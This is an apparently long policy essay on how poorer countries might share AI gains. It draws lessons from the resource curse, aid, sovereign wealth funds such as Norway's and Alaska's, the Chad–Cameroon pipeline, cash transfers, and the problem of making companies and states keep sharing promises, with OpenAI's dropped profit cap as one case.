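Foreign aid resembles an AI payment more closely than oil does, because it comes from abroad and usually goes to poor countries. Economists disagree about whether aid is a curse. Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol argued in 2008 that large amounts of aid had weakened democracy in recipient countries and done more damage than oil. Dalgaard and Olsson, whom Caselli and Michaels cite, compared countries, also in 2008, and argued that natural resources encourage corruption more than aid does.

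One reason for the disagreement is that donors often give more to countries in trouble, so aid and bad government can occur together even when aid is not the cause. Donors also attach conditions and audits to much of their aid, so an AI payment that came as a right, with no conditions, might affect a government more like oil royalties than like aid. Removing the conditions would give the recipient more freedom but also remove a check on its officials.

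### The intelligence curse

Some writers on AI expect a version of the resource curse in the countries that build the technology. Luke Drago developed the idea from an essay by Rudolf Laine. His *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies invest in people mainly because people produce taxes and profits, or because they can vote or revolt. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply than people, most of those taxes and profits would come from AI, so governments would have less reason to pay for schools and companies would have less reason to hire.

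Drago compares such AI to oil because it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few companies and states control it, and its owners can earn money from it without many workers. A sign of this problem would be a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States, so these governments still depend mostly on taxes that people pay. Drago also thinks the harm from AI could last longer, since oil states expect to run out of oil or customers and so have a reason to develop other industries.

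Outcomes vary widely even among oil states. Drago quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in 1971, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. By 2010, deaths among young children had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they feel threatened, and otherwise tend to keep the money.

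An important objection is that companies choose where to build computing power, whereas the location of oil is fixed. A company will put an expensive data center only where it expects reliable electricity, fair courts and skilled engineers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so companies must repeatedly decide whether to keep investing in the same country. A host state that neglected its institutions could therefore lose the industry, while an oil state would still have its oil. The United States and China also had varied economies and working tax systems before AI became valuable. If Havranek and colleagues are right about institutions, this should protect both countries to some extent.

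But data centers need a narrower range of public services than people do. Oil states often have excellent ports and pipelines but poor schools, and a host state could likewise maintain its power grid and commercial courts while neglecting everything else. If AI also did the engineers' work, companies would have even less need for an educated population.

Voting is another reason to doubt the analogy. Pensioners in rich democracies earn little and still receive generous benefits, partly because so many of them vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could use their votes in the same way. This protection would be much weaker in a dictatorship, where AI could also help the police detect a revolt before it started.

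AI also differs from oil today in that companies, not governments, keep most of the profit, as foreign oil companies once did. If AI followed the pattern in Andersen and Ross's history of oil, the political danger would grow when governments took over the money, as Senator Sanders's fund would partly do. But leaving the profit with the companies would do little for workers whom AI had replaced. In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company, recommends making AI tools cheap and teaching as many people as possible to use them, so that they can keep earning a living. Ng admits to being unsure of the answer. The approach would work only as long as people with AI produced more than AI alone.

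If AI replaced many of the exporters and office workers in a country without an AI industry, the government would lose tax income without gaining any from AI companies. It might come to depend on payments from abroad, and would then have more reason to please donors than its own citizens.

### How large a payment would be risky

None of these studies gives a safe limit, but their results allow a rough inference. The table assumes a country with income of $1,000 per person and government revenue of $100 per person, then adds payments of the sizes produced in the earlier examples.

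| Yearly payment | Amount per person | Share of national income | Compared with the government's own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion fund, divided equally among the world's people | $1.23 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Windfall Clause payment from one company with $2 trillion in profit, divided equally | $21 | 2.1% | 21% |
| Sanders's $350 billion dividend, if divided worldwide | $43 | 4.3% | 43% |
| Global Justice Fund, at its average for sub-Saharan Africa | $88 | 8.8% | 88% |

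Corruption would probably be the first problem to appear. The federal grant that Brollo and colleagues studied supplies about 40% of municipal revenue in Brazil, so a 10% increase in the grant adds only about 4% to a town's budget. The $10 billion fund would add less than that to a government's budget, and the other payments would add far more. A payment of 2% of national income could therefore make a poor country's government more corrupt even if it was too small to affect the currency much.

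The windfall would probably have to be larger to lower taxes and weaken accountability. A government that received 21% of its revenue from abroad would still have to collect taxes, but at 88% it could nearly stop. Andersen and Ross found that the gap in the spread of democracy appeared at $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. That is more than a tenth of income in this example but would hardly matter in Germany.

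Slower growth is the hardest risk to estimate. If Sachs and Warner's results applied to a payment of 8.8% of output, growth would fall by between 0.34 and 0.83 percentage points a year. The payment would still leave the country better off for about 25 years at the lower figure and about 10 at the higher one, but after that its total income would be smaller than if it had received nothing. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because Sachs and Warner's measure includes farm exports and later studies mostly found smaller effects. It also assumes that the government invests none of the money well.

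The form of the payment also affects these risks. Dollars that a government spends on imported vaccines or solar panels do not push up its currency, because nobody exchanges them for local money. Free access to AI brings in no dollars and is harder to steal than cash, though officials could still hand out accounts as favours. Public payments are also safer than secret ones. If the residents of Campos dos Goytacazes had known how much oil money their city received, they might have asked sooner where it was going.

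## Sovereign wealth funds, revenue laws and direct payments

A government that receives a windfall can turn it into a lasting income by investing it and spending only the returns. This works only if every later government leaves the principal alone. Norway has managed this for thirty years, while Nauru lost most of its savings in about a decade. Because governments often fail at this, outsiders have tried to write spending rules for them, and some economists would rather pay citizens directly.

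### Living off the return

Suppose a fund holds $100 billion and earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 2%. It must keep $2 billion of the $5 billion it earns to maintain its purchasing power. The government can spend the other $3 billion, and can do the same every year as long as returns don't fall. That 3% is the real return, or the return after inflation.

The table shows what happens if the government spends more, assuming a steady real return of 3%. All amounts are in today's prices.

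| Yearly spending | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | Never |
| $5 billion | $77 billion | $46 billion | After 31 years |
| $8 billion | $43 billion | Nothing | In year 16 |

Overspending does little visible damage at first. At $5 billion a year, the fund still has more than three-quarters of its money after a decade, and by then the politicians who chose that amount have probably left office.

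Building up a fund also means delaying spending. A country that saved $10 billion a year for 20 years at the same return would have $269 billion, enough to spend about $8 billion a year forever. If it spent the money as it arrived, it would have $10 billion a year for 20 years and then nothing. A rich country can easily wait, but a poor one would go 20 years without the clinics and schools the money could have paid for, for the sake of later generations who will probably be better off. The economists Frederick van der Ploeg and Anthony Venables argued in 2011 that poor countries should therefore spend more of a windfall early, largely on investment at home.

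### Norway

Norway's government made the first deposit into its oil fund, about 2 billion kroner, on May 30, 1996, according to *The Finance Speech* by the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026). By the end of September 2026 the fund held 22,014 billion kroner (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about $2.3 trillion. It owns an average of 1.5% of every listed company in the world, according to trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026).

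According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the state's entire net cash flow from petroleum goes into the fund. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. Under a guideline from 2001, these withdrawals should on average match the fund's expected real return, which the ministry puts at 3%. In a normal year they should be well below that, so that the government can spend more in a recession.

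Norway's government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about 2.8% of the fund's value in September, but it pays for roughly a quarter of the national budget.

Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the state's oil revenue does not push up the krone until the government spends it. The finance ministry decides how much to hold in shares, currently 70%, and parliament endorses the choice. The central bank picks the investments without political direction. Managing the fund cost 0.038% of its value in 2025.

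Norway's guideline has lasted without being part of the constitution. According to Tangen, Norway set up an earlier fund, the State Reserve Fund, in 1904 and wrote it into the constitution. It invested in British, French and German government bonds, which investors then considered about as safe as any, but the First World War destroyed much of their value, and Norway closed the fund in 1925. Broad agreement among the political parties has probably done more for the present fund than legal status could.

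Luck has helped too. In 2010 the fund's managers expected shares to return 7% a year. Over the past 15 years shares returned 11% in dollars, which Tangen attributes "largely" to luck. The state's net cash flow from petroleum since 1996 has been about 13,000 billion kroner in 2026 prices, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*. The fund is worth far more than this, even though the government has withdrawn money throughout. A country that started a similar fund now could not count on such returns.

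### Alaska

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income into a permanent fund. The state constitution allows the government to spend the fund's earnings, but the principal can only be invested. The fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

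Since 1982 Alaska has paid each eligible resident a yearly dividend from the earnings of its oil wealth fund. A formula linked to the fund's performance used to set the amount. According to *Politicized?*, an opinionated article on the local website Must Read Alaska, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend in 2016, and legislators have negotiated the amount ever since. In 2018 they began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Residents received $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have given them about $3,800 (Bohrer 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*).

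A rule still limits the state's total annual withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over the last five completed fiscal years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). For the 2027 fiscal year, the limit is 5% of $79.9 billion, or $4.0 billion. Nothing settles how much of that should go to residents and how much to schools and police, so politicians argue about it every spring.

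In December 2025 the governor proposed a dividend of about $3,650 for 2026, following the old formula. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that this would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000. They settled on $1,000, which cost $674 million, plus $200 for energy bills. They could afford the $200 because the war in Iran had raised the price of Alaskan oil to about $116 a barrel, compared with the $62 forecast in January. The dividend itself now takes only about a sixth of the yearly withdrawal.

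The withdrawal rate may also be too high. The fund can sustain a 5% draw only if it earns 5% plus inflation, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. It returned 9.02% a year over the ten years to December 2025, above the 8.20% it needed, but 7.92% a year over the last five of those years, below the 9.47% it needed. Legislators also skipped the 2026 transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the principal against inflation.

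Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested the common objection that such payments will make people stop working. They compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividends began. Employment in Alaska did not fall. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, so some people may have cut their hours. Jones and Marinescu think residents' extra spending created jobs that offset any loss, because employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. But Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, so the study is weak evidence about a payment large enough to replace a wage.

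### Funds that ran down

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, took over its phosphate mines soon after independence in 1968 and put part of the income into a trust for use after the phosphate ran out. By common estimates, the trust's value fell from about 1.3 billion Australian dollars in 1991 to 138 million in 2002. The government borrowed heavily to cover its deficits and lost money on foreign property, an airline and a West End musical. In 2004 it had to give up its best-known asset, a Melbourne office tower, to pay creditors.

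At a 3% withdrawal rate, the trust could have paid out 39 million Australian dollars a year indefinitely, or about 3,900 for each Nauruan. When Nauru and foreign donors set up a new trust in 2015, they put donor representatives on the committee that runs it and planned to let it grow without withdrawals until 2033.

Timor-Leste followed the Norwegian model more closely. Under a 2005 law, all its petroleum income goes into a fund. The government can normally withdraw 3% of the country's petroleum wealth each year, including the estimated value of oil and gas still underground. Parliament can approve a larger withdrawal if the government explains why it serves the country's long-term interest, and Parliament has done so in most years since 2009.

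Timor-Leste's Petroleum Fund held about $18 billion at the end of 2024, or roughly $13,000 per citizen. The country's last producing field shut down in 2025, and a larger one, Greater Sunrise, remains undeveloped after decades of negotiation. If the government withdrew $1.3 billion a year and the fund earned 3% after inflation, the money would last about 18 years. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have warned that the fund could run out in the 2030s.

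Timor-Leste had a stronger case than Norway for spending early, because it became independent in 2002 with ruined infrastructure and widespread malnutrition. Its government brought electricity to most of the country. Whether the extra spending was wise depends on whether its other projects earn more than the fund would have, and critics doubt that several costly ones will. The rule limiting withdrawals was too easy to bend, because the politicians who wanted the extra money could also approve the reasons for taking it.

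### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

In Chad, the World Bank tried to enforce the rules from outside. Chad had oil in the south but no coast, so it needed a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the Atlantic. A consortium of ExxonMobil, Chevron and Malaysia's Petronas was willing to build one but wanted the Bank to take part, because governments are less likely to seize a project that the Bank supports. Human rights groups warned that President Idriss Déby would spend the income on his army, so the Bank made its support depend on a law that fixed in advance how Chad would spend the money.

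Chad's parliament passed its oil revenue law at the end of 1998, and the World Bank approved the project in June 2000. The Bank's loans covered a small part of the project's cost of about $4 billion. The oil companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into an account in London. A committee that included members of civil society groups had to approve spending before ministries could use the money. The law also fixed how the money was divided, but parliament changed the shares in December 2005, little more than two years after the oil began to flow.

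| From each $100 of royalties and dividends | Original law | After the 2005 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Savings for future generations | $10.00 | $0 |
| Priority sectors, such as health, education and roads | $72.00 | $65.00, with security added to the list |
| Oil-producing region | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| General budget | $13.50 | $30.00 |

The law had gaps from the start. It did not cover the companies' $25 million signing bonus, and Chad spent about $4.5 million of that on weapons. It also left out oil from new fields and the companies' income tax, which later became a large source of revenue. Earmarking was also weak because a government that spends oil money on schools can move what it used to spend on schools to the army.

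In January 2006 the Bank responded to the amendment by suspending its loans to Chad and having the London account frozen. Chad threatened to stop the flow of oil. Rebels attacked the capital in April, which strengthened Déby's argument that the country needed weapons. In July Chad agreed with the Bank to spend 70% of its budget on priority sectors, but military spending kept rising.

By then Chad hardly needed the Bank, because high oil prices had raised its oil income to around $1 billion a year, far above the original forecasts. In September 2008 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed on the project, less than a month's oil income, and the Bank withdrew. In 2009 the Bank's independent evaluators concluded that the pipeline worked well but the project had failed in its main purpose of reducing poverty.

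The World Bank had the most power over Chad before the pipeline was built, when Chad could not yet export its oil. Afterwards, Chad had oil income and a way to export its oil, and the Bank could withhold only loans that Chad no longer needed.

### Publishing the payments

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which British prime minister Tony Blair launched in 2002, asks for less than the World Bank did. More than 50 countries have joined voluntarily. In each one, oil, gas and mining companies publish what they pay the government, the government publishes what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the two. If companies report paying $100 million and the treasury reports receiving $92 million, the $8 million difference has to be explained. A committee of officials, companies and civil society groups oversees the work. Members must now also publish new contracts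 and the names of the people who ultimately own the companies.

The reports have uncovered large unpaid sums, notably in Nigeria. But they mainly show the revenue coming in, and much of the resource curse concerns what happens to the money afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much the initiative has changed. Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016) examined the first 16 countries to comply fully and found that they did no better on most measures of governance and development than they had before, or than other countries did. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) found that membership partly offset the tendency of mineral-rich countries to become more corrupt. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) concluded that the initiative had met its narrower goals, such as publishing data and making disclosure normal, but that evidence of any wider effect was much weaker. Countries choose whether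 to join, so any difference between members and other countries may come from the kind of government that volunteers.

Who receives information about resource wealth seems to matter. After companies found gas off northern Mozambique, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment. In some communities they told only the local leaders about the discovery, and in others they told residents as well. Leaders captured more of the benefits for themselves when only they were told. When residents also knew, they took more part in local decisions and there was less violence. An AI fund could apply this cheaply by announcing in local languages how much it paid each government per person.

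### Paying citizens directly

Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development set out the oil-to-cash proposal in 2011. A government would divide part of its oil income equally among citizens and then tax the payments like other income. If each person received $88 and paid a quarter of it in tax, the treasury would still collect $22 per person. Moss expects people who see the tax leave their payment to ask what the government does with it. Citizens would also know exactly what they were due, unlike the residents of Brazil's oil towns, who mostly underestimated their city's income.

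A family can spend $88 on food or school uniforms, but it cannot buy a road or a vaccination programme. The plan would also require politicians to give up money they control, which may be why no government has adopted it in full.

Iran came close to a national version in December 2010. For decades it had sold fuel, electricity and bread at home for far less than they were worth. The government raised these prices sharply and paid 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time, for each member of a registered household. More than 70 million people, most of the population, received the money. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) estimated that the payments came to 29% of a median household's income and found no evidence that they made people work less.

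The payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, so the government ran short of money, and it never raised the amount in line with inflation. Prices more than doubled in the next four years, and by 2019 the same 455,000 rials was worth about $4. Inflation let Iran's government cut the payment without the public decision that Alaska's legislators must make to cut a dividend. Any AI dividend would therefore need a rule that adjusts it for inflation.

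Payments on this scale might also raise local prices, leaving neighbours who received nothing worse off. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. The charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part and varied how many neighbouring villages did. In the areas that received them, the payments came to more than 15% of local output over a year.

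About a year and a half later, recipients were spending considerably more than similar households elsewhere. Households that had received nothing were also spending about 13% more, mainly because they earned more from paid work as local businesses sold more. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50, apparently because shops and workshops had the spare capacity to serve more customers without much hiring or investment.

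This is encouraging evidence for payments from abroad, though it comes from one part of one country. If a whole country received 15% of its output every year, its firms would soon run out of spare capacity and its currency would probably rise. The charity also paid people through their phones without involving the government, so the study doesn't show whether a ministry could do the same honestly.

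### One world fund or many national ones

States could save AI income in one shared fund, like the World Sovereign Fund that Chancel and colleagues propose, or each could save its own share. No such global fund exists, so comparing the two options means inferring from national funds how a global one would perform.

A single fund would spread its investments widely and cost little to run. Norway pays about $380,000 a year to manage every $1 billion it invests, and a small state would probably pay proportionally more. No government could raid the fund alone, so losses like Nauru's could not easily happen again. But a mistake would hurt every country at once, and the largest contributors would expect control.

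Norway's fund also avoids a conflict between earning money and pursuing political aims, which would be hard for a world fund to avoid. The Ministry of Finance insists that the fund exists only to save, and leaves political aims to the budget. Even so, the ministry worries that foreigners may see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy. Many people who want public ownership of AI companies want to influence the companies as well as earn money from them. A world fund that voted its shares to slow down a developer could lower its own income, which every recipient would notice.

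National funds are accountable to the people who own the money, which gives citizens a reason to defend them. But they work best where institutions are already good, and many of the countries with the strongest claim to AI income have weak ones. A compromise would be to pool the investments but keep a separate account for each country. Each government could withdraw up to a fixed share of its account's average value over five years, as in Alaska, and spend it as it chose. Timor-Leste's experience suggests that governments should not be able to exceed the limit just by giving reasons.

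### Shares in AI companies as insurance

To insure itself against job losses with AI shares, as the "AI growth bond" proposal suggests, a country would need to own a great many of them. Suppose a country of 120 million people has an income of $1,000 per person, AI reduces that income by 2%, or $2.4 billion a year, and AI shares triple in value. If the country spends 3% of its gain each year, it needs a gain of $80 billion to cover the loss, so it must have bought $40 billion of shares beforehand, a third of its yearly income. It could buy fewer shares if it sold them to cover the loss, but the money would then run out.

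Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi as governments that could capture AI gains through ownership instead of tax. But both had a great deal of money to invest, and the countries that most need this insurance are unlikely to have $40 billion.

The insurance also has gaps. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so shares bring large gains only if AI companies earn more than expected. Some harm may come without any profit to share, for example if call centers replace their staff with a free open-weight model. A fund might also hold the wrong companies. Holding shares across the whole market, as Norway does, would reduce that risk but weaken the insurance, because AI companies would make up only part of the fund.

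AI could also disappoint investors. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* models an "AI correction" in which spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Shares fall by 53%, but the whole fund falls by only 35% because its bonds gain value. If that happened to Norway's fund at its September size, the spending planned for 2027 would be 4.3% of what was left, well above the 3% guideline. A country that held AI shares only as insurance would lose money on them, but the event it had insured against would not have happened. If it relied on the fund to pay its nurses, though, it would have to cut their wages or draw on its savings.

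The value of foreign shares also depends on what the host state allows. American shares make up slightly more than half of the index that Norway's fund follows. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* estimates that the fund could lose 30–40% of its value if the world split into rival blocs, with tariffs and limits on foreign investment. A small African state that owned shares in American AI companies would have little recourse if the US government froze them during a dispute.

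### Conditions from outside

Whoever pays for an AI fund will probably want a say in how governments spend the money. They would have one advantage over the World Bank in Chad. Chad kept its oil when the Bank left, but a country that depended on yearly payments from abroad would lose them if it broke the rules. This inference holds only if the payer is willing to stop paying, which would also punish citizens who had done nothing wrong.

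A host state could also use the same power to punish a government for a digital services tax or an unwelcome vote at the United Nations. Limiting the conditions in advance to a few that anyone can check, such as publishing every payment and withdrawal, would make this harder, as would letting an independent panel decide whether a government had broken them.

Conditions on what governments buy would probably fail even if they were strict. Chad could call weapons a priority, and governments can easily move money between ministries. Direct payments are easier to check, because a citizen who was promised $20 knows whether the money arrived.

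## Whether a promise to share survives once the gains arrive

An AI fund can pay out only what companies and host states put into it. Most proposals ask them to promise now and pay years later, when the sums may be much larger. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone gains by making a promise today but will have reason to break it later. People who foresee this have little reason to rely on the promise.

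### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose an AI company wins customers and goodwill by promising poorer countries a tenth of its future gains. When the gains arrive years later, the company decides whether to pay. Assume that breaking the promise would cost it $5 billion in lost customers, departing staff and bad publicity, however much it owes. If the gains are $20 billion, it owes $2 billion and pays, because refusing would cost more. If the gains are $200 billion, it owes $20 billion and would save $15 billion by refusing.

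If breaking the promise costs a fixed $5 billion, the company keeps its word only while its gains stay below $50 billion. The table also includes a case in which breaking the promise costs the company 15% of its gains, perhaps because the countries it cheated stop buying from it.

| Gains | Amount owed | If breaking the promise costs $5 billion | If breaking it costs 15% of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
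| $20 billion | $2 billion | Pays | Pays, because refusing costs $3 billion |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | Refuses and saves $15 billion | Pays, because refusing costs $30 billion |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | Refuses and saves $195 billion | Pays, because refusing costs $300 billion |

Countries should therefore value such a promise at less than its face amount. If the company has a 90% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 10% chance of gaining $200 billion, it owes $3.8 billion on average. With the fixed cost of defaulting, it will pay only $1.8 billion on average, because it will default if it gains $200 billion. A one-time cost deters default even less when payments are due yearly. A company that owed $2 billion a year would recover a $5 billion loss by the third year of not paying.

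A broken promise can also leave people worse off than if no promise had been made. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that had planned on the benefits could end up more vulnerable if a host state suddenly withdrew them. For example, a health ministry that had hired nurses with shared AI revenue would have to lay them off.

An enforceable contract leaves the company less to gain from breaking its promise, because a judge can order it to pay everything it owes. The Windfall Clause relies on this. But the two sides can always agree to change the terms, so the contract binds the company only while the other side insists on it.

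### The obsolescing bargain

When an oil or mining agreement was broken, the government claiming a share was usually the one that broke it. Suppose a company is considering a $2 billion copper mine that will bring in $400 million a year after running costs. A government eager for the investment offers a 25% tax, which lets the company keep $300 million a year and recover its money in under seven years. Once the mine is open, the government raises the tax to 90%. The company now keeps only $40 million a year, but that is better than abandoning the mine. It would never have built the mine on those terms, because recovering the $2 billion would have taken 50 years.

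The economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). The company has more power before it invests, since it can take its money elsewhere. Once it has spent the money on a mine, it loses that power and the original bargain becomes obsolete. Also in 1971, Chile nationalised its largest copper mines and subtracted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left two American companies with nothing for their biggest mines. Oil-producing governments increased their share of profits in the same period.

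Governments don't always use this power fully. A government that wants more mines has to consider how its treatment of one investor will look to the next. Companies also protect themselves, as the oil companies in Chad did by bringing in the World Bank, although the Bank lost its own leverage over Chad once the pipeline was finished.

A copper company's investment sits in the country that claims a share, so that country's bargaining position improves over time. A country claiming a share of AI gains has the opposite problem, because an AI company's chips, staff and models are mostly in the host state, where a claimant such as Ethiopia can't seize them. As the company grows, it needs Ethiopia's goodwill less, while the sum it would owe rises. This suggests that countries without an AI industry have their best chance of obtaining a firm commitment before the gains arrive, as developing countries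 found when industrial states renegotiated the seabed terms in 1994.

Host states still have power over their own AI companies after those companies have invested. The United States could raise taxes on data centers that companies have already built there, but the money would go to the American treasury.

### OpenAI's profit cap

The best-known promise by an AI company to share a windfall lasted about six years. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said it would limit what investors and employees could earn, and that any return above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion.

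OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also reserved the right to change the arrangement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It had committed to the mission of benefiting humanity, and the cap was only a means of pursuing it.

The cap was also looser than it sounded. OpenAI negotiated it with each investor separately, so outsiders could not work out how large a windfall had to be before the nonprofit received anything. Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

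In May 2025 OpenAI said it would remove the cap. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI had been greater than expected and the change would make it easier to raise money. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now own ordinary stock with no limit on its value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

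Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table uses $1 trillion as an illustrative total of the old caps for all investors and employees.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

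On these figures, the foundation is better off with its stake if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that it loses, and it loses most in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap. The warrant would recover some of the loss, but OpenAI does not say how many shares the foundation would get from it. The real total of the caps may also have been quite different.

The foundation's stake has a clear advantage over the cap because it already exists. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). If new shares have not diluted the foundation's 26% stake, it was worth about $222 billion at that valuation.

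The foundation has so far given away very little. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's 2025 tax filing. The foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, which made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because it received its stake only in late October. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) describes its first big commitment, $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. Other countries may benefit from new treatments, but none received shares or a right to payment.

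OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns before it had made a profit, so nobody ever had to pay under it. Investors might have preferred rivals without a cap, which mattered more as OpenAI needed more capital. Dropping the cap was easy because the nonprofit foundation that held the right to the excess agreed to exchange that right. Seven of the foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board.

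The only outsiders with much influence were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Taylor, the board's chair, says OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with them. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late. No foreign government had any such role, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

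### The 0.7% aid target

Governments have a much longer record of promising a share of their income. The UN General Assembly set the 0.7% aid target in 1970. The OECD (2026) reports that only four of the 34 members of its aid committee, which includes most of the large donors, exceeded the target in 2025: Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%).

Average aid has moved further from the 0.7% target, falling from 0.37% of donors' income in 2023 to 0.34% in 2024 and 0.26% in 2025, according to Focus 2030, a French advocacy group. The OECD's *Preliminary Official Development Assistance Levels in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% from 2024 after adjusting for inflation. Meeting the target would have taken about $469 billion, and the $295 billion shortfall is more than twice the combined annual revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.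 Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, report that aid is projected to fall another 6.9% in 2026.

American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, but this broke no promise because the United States never accepted the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Britain accepted the target. According to the UK government's *Statistics on International Development Provisional UK ODA Spend 2025*, it began spending 0.7% in 2013 and wrote the target into law in 2015. It then cut aid to 0.5% in 2021. If the government misses the target, the law requires a minister to explain why to Parliament, but no court can order the government to pay.

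The aid target costs more in cash as a country grows richer, while the penalty for missing it is still only some criticism abroad. Norway, Sweden and Denmark have nevertheless met it for more than forty years. Recipients have no more power over Norway than over Britain, so Norway probably meets the target because its voters and parties support aid. A host state's promise to share AI gains would be safest if its own citizens wanted it kept. American plans for a public stake in AI, however, are popular partly because the dividends would go to Americans.

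### Ways to make a promise harder to break

**Handing over shares in advance** means that nobody has to decide to pay once the gains arrive. If the company in the opening example gave poorer countries a tenth of its shares while it was worth $20 billion, the gift would cost existing owners $2 billion. If the company were later worth $200 billion, the countries would already hold $20 billion, and taking it back would mean seizing property. The company could still refuse to pay dividends or reduce the value of the countries' shares by selling new ones cheaply to its friends, and the host state could freeze the holding. Companies are most likely to agree early, when they are short of cash but can spare some shares.

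In escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and releases it only if both sides keep their word. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests it as a speculative option for agreements between states. As a precedent, when Iran and the United States ended the hostage crisis in 1981, they set aside $1 billion of Iranian money in an account to pay Americans with successful claims against Iran. Iran had to refill the account when it ran low, and claimants received more than $2 billion. The arrangement worked largely because the United States had already frozen Iran's money.

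An escrow deposit has to be large to deter a company from breaking its promise. If the company owed $20 billion and would suffer $5 billion in reputational damage by not paying, it would also have to risk losing more than $15 billion from the account. Few companies would leave that much cash idle. They could deposit their own shares instead, which would presumably also make the penalty grow with the gains.

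A treaty would bind the host state, which could then collect the money from its companies. Justen suggests setting the consequences of a breach in advance, such as sanctions, and having an international body check compliance, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. Even so, small countries find it hard to punish large ones. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed the country to ignore American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. It never did so, and spent years asking for a settlement.

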